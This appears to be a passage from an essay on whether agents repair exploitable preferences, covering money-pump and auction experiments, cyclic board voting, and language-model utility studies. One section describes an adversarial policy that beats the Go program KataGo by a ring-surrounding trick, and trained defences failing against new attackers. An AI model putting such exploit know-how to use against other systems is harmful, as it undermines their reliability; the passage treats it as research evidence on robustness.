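Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that being exploited in one setting changed what people did in another. After losing money to a trader, people also reversed their preferences less often when the bets were hypothetical and nobody could trade against them. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the prizes in these hypothetical bets were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mostly became consistent by lowering the price they put on the risky bet.

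Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren followed this up in 2007 and found that exploitation also tended to lower the prices people put on long shots outside the preference-reversal task. So the subjects had changed more than the answers that had cost them money.

Whether this was an improvement depends on why the original prices were high. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right that people start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough, the same mistake would affect other long shots, and lower prices would correct it. But someone who enjoys long shots might now sell them for less than they are worth to her, because the repair spread beyond the original exploit to preferences that didn't need it.

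Cherry and Shogren also found that hypothetical examples of a money pump had much the same effects on people as real losses, so people could learn without losing anything. This makes patching cheaper than it looks in the break-even model, where the agent learns only from losses.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that any of this explains how people behave in ordinary markets. They argue that people rarely meet a transparent money pump in daily life, except in a confidence trick, and that they probably protect themselves with simple habits such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by e-mail. Such a habit is a crude patch that blocks a large class of exploits with almost no effort but leaves the person's preferences as inconsistent as before.

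### Markets without a money pump

Mistakes can lose people money in ordinary markets too, though less directly. In a 1996 experiment, James Cox and David Grether put people in groups of five and asked each to name a price for selling a bet. The person who asked the least sold it at the second-lowest asking price, and the other four had to play it. Cox and Grether held five auctions in a row for each bet, so subjects could see how their decisions turned out.

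Among people who chose the safe bet, the share who asked a higher price for the risky one fell from 75 per cent in the first auction to about 28 per cent in the fifth. Among those who chose the risky bet, the share who asked a higher price for the safe one rose from about 8 to 33 per cent. Mistakes became less frequent overall and about equally common in both directions, as they would be if people were sometimes careless. The market may have corrected a bias, or people may have lowered their prices for reasons unrelated to what the bets were worth to them.

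Loomes and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of a bet's value move their prices towards the market price. Suppose five people ask $3, $4, $6, $8 and $9 for the risky bet, and the market price is $4. The last three will lower their prices if they follow the market. Nobody thinks the safe bet is worth more than $4, so its prices vary much less and following the market hardly changes them. Reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned anything about their own preferences.

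Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2006) ran two experiments to find out what drives the change. They found little sign that people follow market prices, but strong evidence that people lower their prices after a bad outcome. The usual reversals disappeared after a certain amount of experience. With further experience, people began to make the opposite mistake, choosing the risky bet but pricing the safe one higher.

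The odds may explain this. Over five plays, a person is almost certain to lose the risky bet above at least once, but has only about a 13 per cent chance of losing the safe bet. If people cut their price for a bet after each loss and don't raise it enough after a win, their price for the risky bet will keep falling past the point where it matches their choices.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to exploit. The trader sells the person the safe bet at her high price, swaps it for the risky one, and buys that back at her low price. So people who responded to each bad result removed one weakness but gradually acquired another. Similarly, the agent with overlapping cycles created a new cycle when it reversed one preference.

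In their own experiment, Loomes and colleagues tried to separate learning from the influence of market prices. As the market was repeated, preference reversal did not shrink, but another inconsistency did: the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept for it. But List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. The effect of market experience seems to depend on the inconsistency and on the kind of market.

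One reason is that a market corrects only the mistakes that cost people money. Suppose a woman bids $7 for a bet that is worth $5 to her. If the price is $6, she buys it, overpays by $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $8, she doesn't buy it, and if it is $4, she gets a good deal. Her bid was too high in both cases, but nothing prompts her to change it. Loomes and colleagues argue that even after many auctions, we should expect accurate bids only from the people whose bids determine the price, since everyone else can stay inconsistent without losing money.

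### Company boards and majority votes

Organizations can keep an exploitable way of choosing for a long time. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Its three members might rank three plans as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

On a three-member board that decides by majority vote, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences are cyclic.

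Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that either exploitability does them little harm in practice or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He makes a similar point about democracies, whose preferences can change whenever a new party takes power. He considers both examples suggestive rather than decisive.

The examples would be stronger if we knew how often boards have cyclic preferences. Cycles may be rare if board members usually agree, or differ only on a single scale, such as how much to spend. Competition also can't eliminate majority voting if all of a company's rivals use it. Within these limits, the inference is reasonable, since a company that lost large sums this way would have a strong reason to try something else.

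A board can also patch its procedure without changing what anyone wants. If it refuses to reopen a question once it has voted, nobody can waste the company's money by leading the board round the cycle repeatedly. But the order of the votes then determines the result. If the board first votes between X and Y and then compares the winner with Z, it chooses Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ends with X, and if it starts with Z and X, it ends with Y. A chair who sets the order and knows everyone's ranking can therefore get whichever plan he likes.

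### Go programs that lose to the same trick

Researchers have also exploited computer programs, repaired them and attacked them again. The clearest example comes from the board game Go. A Go program that loses to a trick has misjudged the position, so making its preferences more coherent would not help. The results are still useful evidence about whether a repair that blocks known attacks also blocks new ones.

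KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its most effective strategy is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the stones. Human players can learn this strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

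Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first was to train KataGo on positions that people had constructed to illustrate the attack. The second was to train an attacker, train KataGo against it, and repeat this many times. The third was to use a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences worked against already known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program.

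Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the training had taught the program to handle only particular versions of the trick. Similarly, a ban on one swap protects the painting's owner only until the trader finds another route.

This is a warning about patches that an agent learns from examples. It applies less to choice rules like Thornley's or Petersen's, which come with proofs that cover every series of trades meeting certain conditions, including trades nobody has tried. Nobody has a comparable proof for a Go program's judgment of the board. An agent that learned to avoid exploits only by practising against traders would be more like KataGo.

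### Coherence in language models

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, provide more direct evidence about preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then looked for utilities that would predict each model's choices. The choices of more capable models fitted such utilities better and contained fewer cycles. More capable models also came closer to valuing each gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes.

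This seems to support Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers, but not his explanation. The researchers compared different models that developers had already trained, so the greater coherence came from training. Nobody had exploited these models, and the models hadn't inspected and repaired their own preferences.

The method also makes it hard to detect preferential gaps. If a model's answers vary, or depend on which option comes first, a fitted utility function will assign the two options roughly equal utility, even if the model has a gap between them. To tell a gap from indifference, a researcher would have to add a small bonus to one option.

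Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the cultural values a language model appears to hold change with how the questions are presented. Preference reversal is a similar problem in people. A study that asked people only to choose between bets could find their choices consistent and miss the conflict that appears when they also set prices. Consistent answers to one kind of question are therefore limited evidence that a model has a single utility function behind all its behaviour.

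More intelligent agents are also not always more coherent. Bales cites research suggesting that many nonhuman animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility, while humans violate them in various ways. The trend in language models might continue as they become more capable, or it might weaken as they face more complicated choices than the briefly described ones in these tests.
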